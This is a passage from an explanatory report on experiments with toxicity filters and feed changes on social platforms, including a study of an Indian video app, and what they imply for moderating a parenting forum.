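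The filter also seems to have made people's own posts and comments less toxic. Average toxicity fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Nextdoor's trials found no such change, perhaps because the typical Nextdoor member saw so little offensive content. On Facebook and Twitter, the filter hid about one item in 14, including many that people might otherwise have answered angrily.

This is the most encouraging result for a community, since everyone benefits if members who see fewer insults also write fewer. None of these experiments could measure that wider benefit, because the extension hid toxic content only in the volunteers' feeds and the people around them behaved as before.

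*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studied a far larger group on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the study. The platform replaced personalised recommendations with randomly chosen posts for 2 million people and left the feeds of 6 million others unchanged. People who had watched a lot of toxic posts were then recommended fewer of them, although the platform didn't filter these posts out. The study defined toxic posts as abusive political content, especially attacks on India's Muslim minority.

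Over a month, people with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts, but they also spent 35% less time on the app and viewed 14% fewer posts of any kind. Toxic posts fell only from about 7.7% to 6.5% of what they saw, so much of the drop in toxic posts viewed came from using the app less.

The average also combines opposite effects on different people. Those who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment saw 49% less of it. Those who had seen the least went from about 10 toxic posts a month to 13, because their personalised feeds had been protecting them.

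People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, but the number they viewed fell by more, so they were more likely to share each toxic post they saw. Kalra found that people with a strong interest in such posts looked for them when the feed stopped showing them, and that the most affected users moved to other apps. In a survey of more than 8,000 users, political attitudes were the same in both groups.

This can't show what would happen if a forum deleted abusive posts, because TipTop users could still find them. It does suggest that showing people less abuse won't quickly change the minds of those who like it, so a forum may still need warnings and bans for members who keep posting it.

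### What this implies for one community

These experiments all followed people across entire platforms, where a feed mixes friends, politicians, strangers and brands, rather than within a single community with its own rules and moderators. The parenting forum differs from these platforms in several ways that could change the result.

The forum's tool would hide much less than the extension did in the mental health experiment. It flags 1.1% of comments at the high threshold in the worked example, while the extension hid 8% of content. It would also hide different things. Suppose a mother writes at 3 a.m., "I hate my useless husband and I can't take this bloody screaming any more." A general toxicity filter set at 0.33 would probably hide her post, but the forum's rule would allow it because she isn't attacking another member. If the tool hid it, she would get no sympathy, and other exhausted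 parents wouldn't learn that someone else felt the same way.

A removal would also apply to everyone, whereas the extension could leave one person unaware of an argument that all their friends were discussing, which might make them feel left out. When a forum removes a comment quickly, hardly anyone sees it, and nobody can join in.

The Reddit result comes closest to evidence about a forum, and it suggests that hiding toxic content has little effect on the average reader's mood. But a forum where regulars have known each other for years may be more like a Facebook feed full of friends, so it should be especially careful about hiding angry or despairing posts by its members.

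These studies weaken an assumption behind flagging tools, that people are hurt less when they see less toxic content. In the mental health experiment, exposure fell by more than 99%, but the average person's symptoms didn't improve. A forum shouldn't promise its members better mental health just because it has installed a filter. It still has good reason to remove threats and personal attacks, mainly to protect their targets, an effect none of these studies measured.

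If the forum runs its own trial, it should add survey questions on how often members felt lonely in the past week and whether they had a conversation on the forum that mattered to them. It should also report results separately for members who say someone attacked them. Most forums couldn't detect a change of 0.15 SD, because detecting one that small took about 650 people who each answered twice.

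At the end of the trial, a small forum could show willing members a few of the comments its tool hid from them, after a warning, and ask which ones they would rather have seen. If members often pick complaints and jokes from people they know, the forum should raise its threshold or rewrite its rule.
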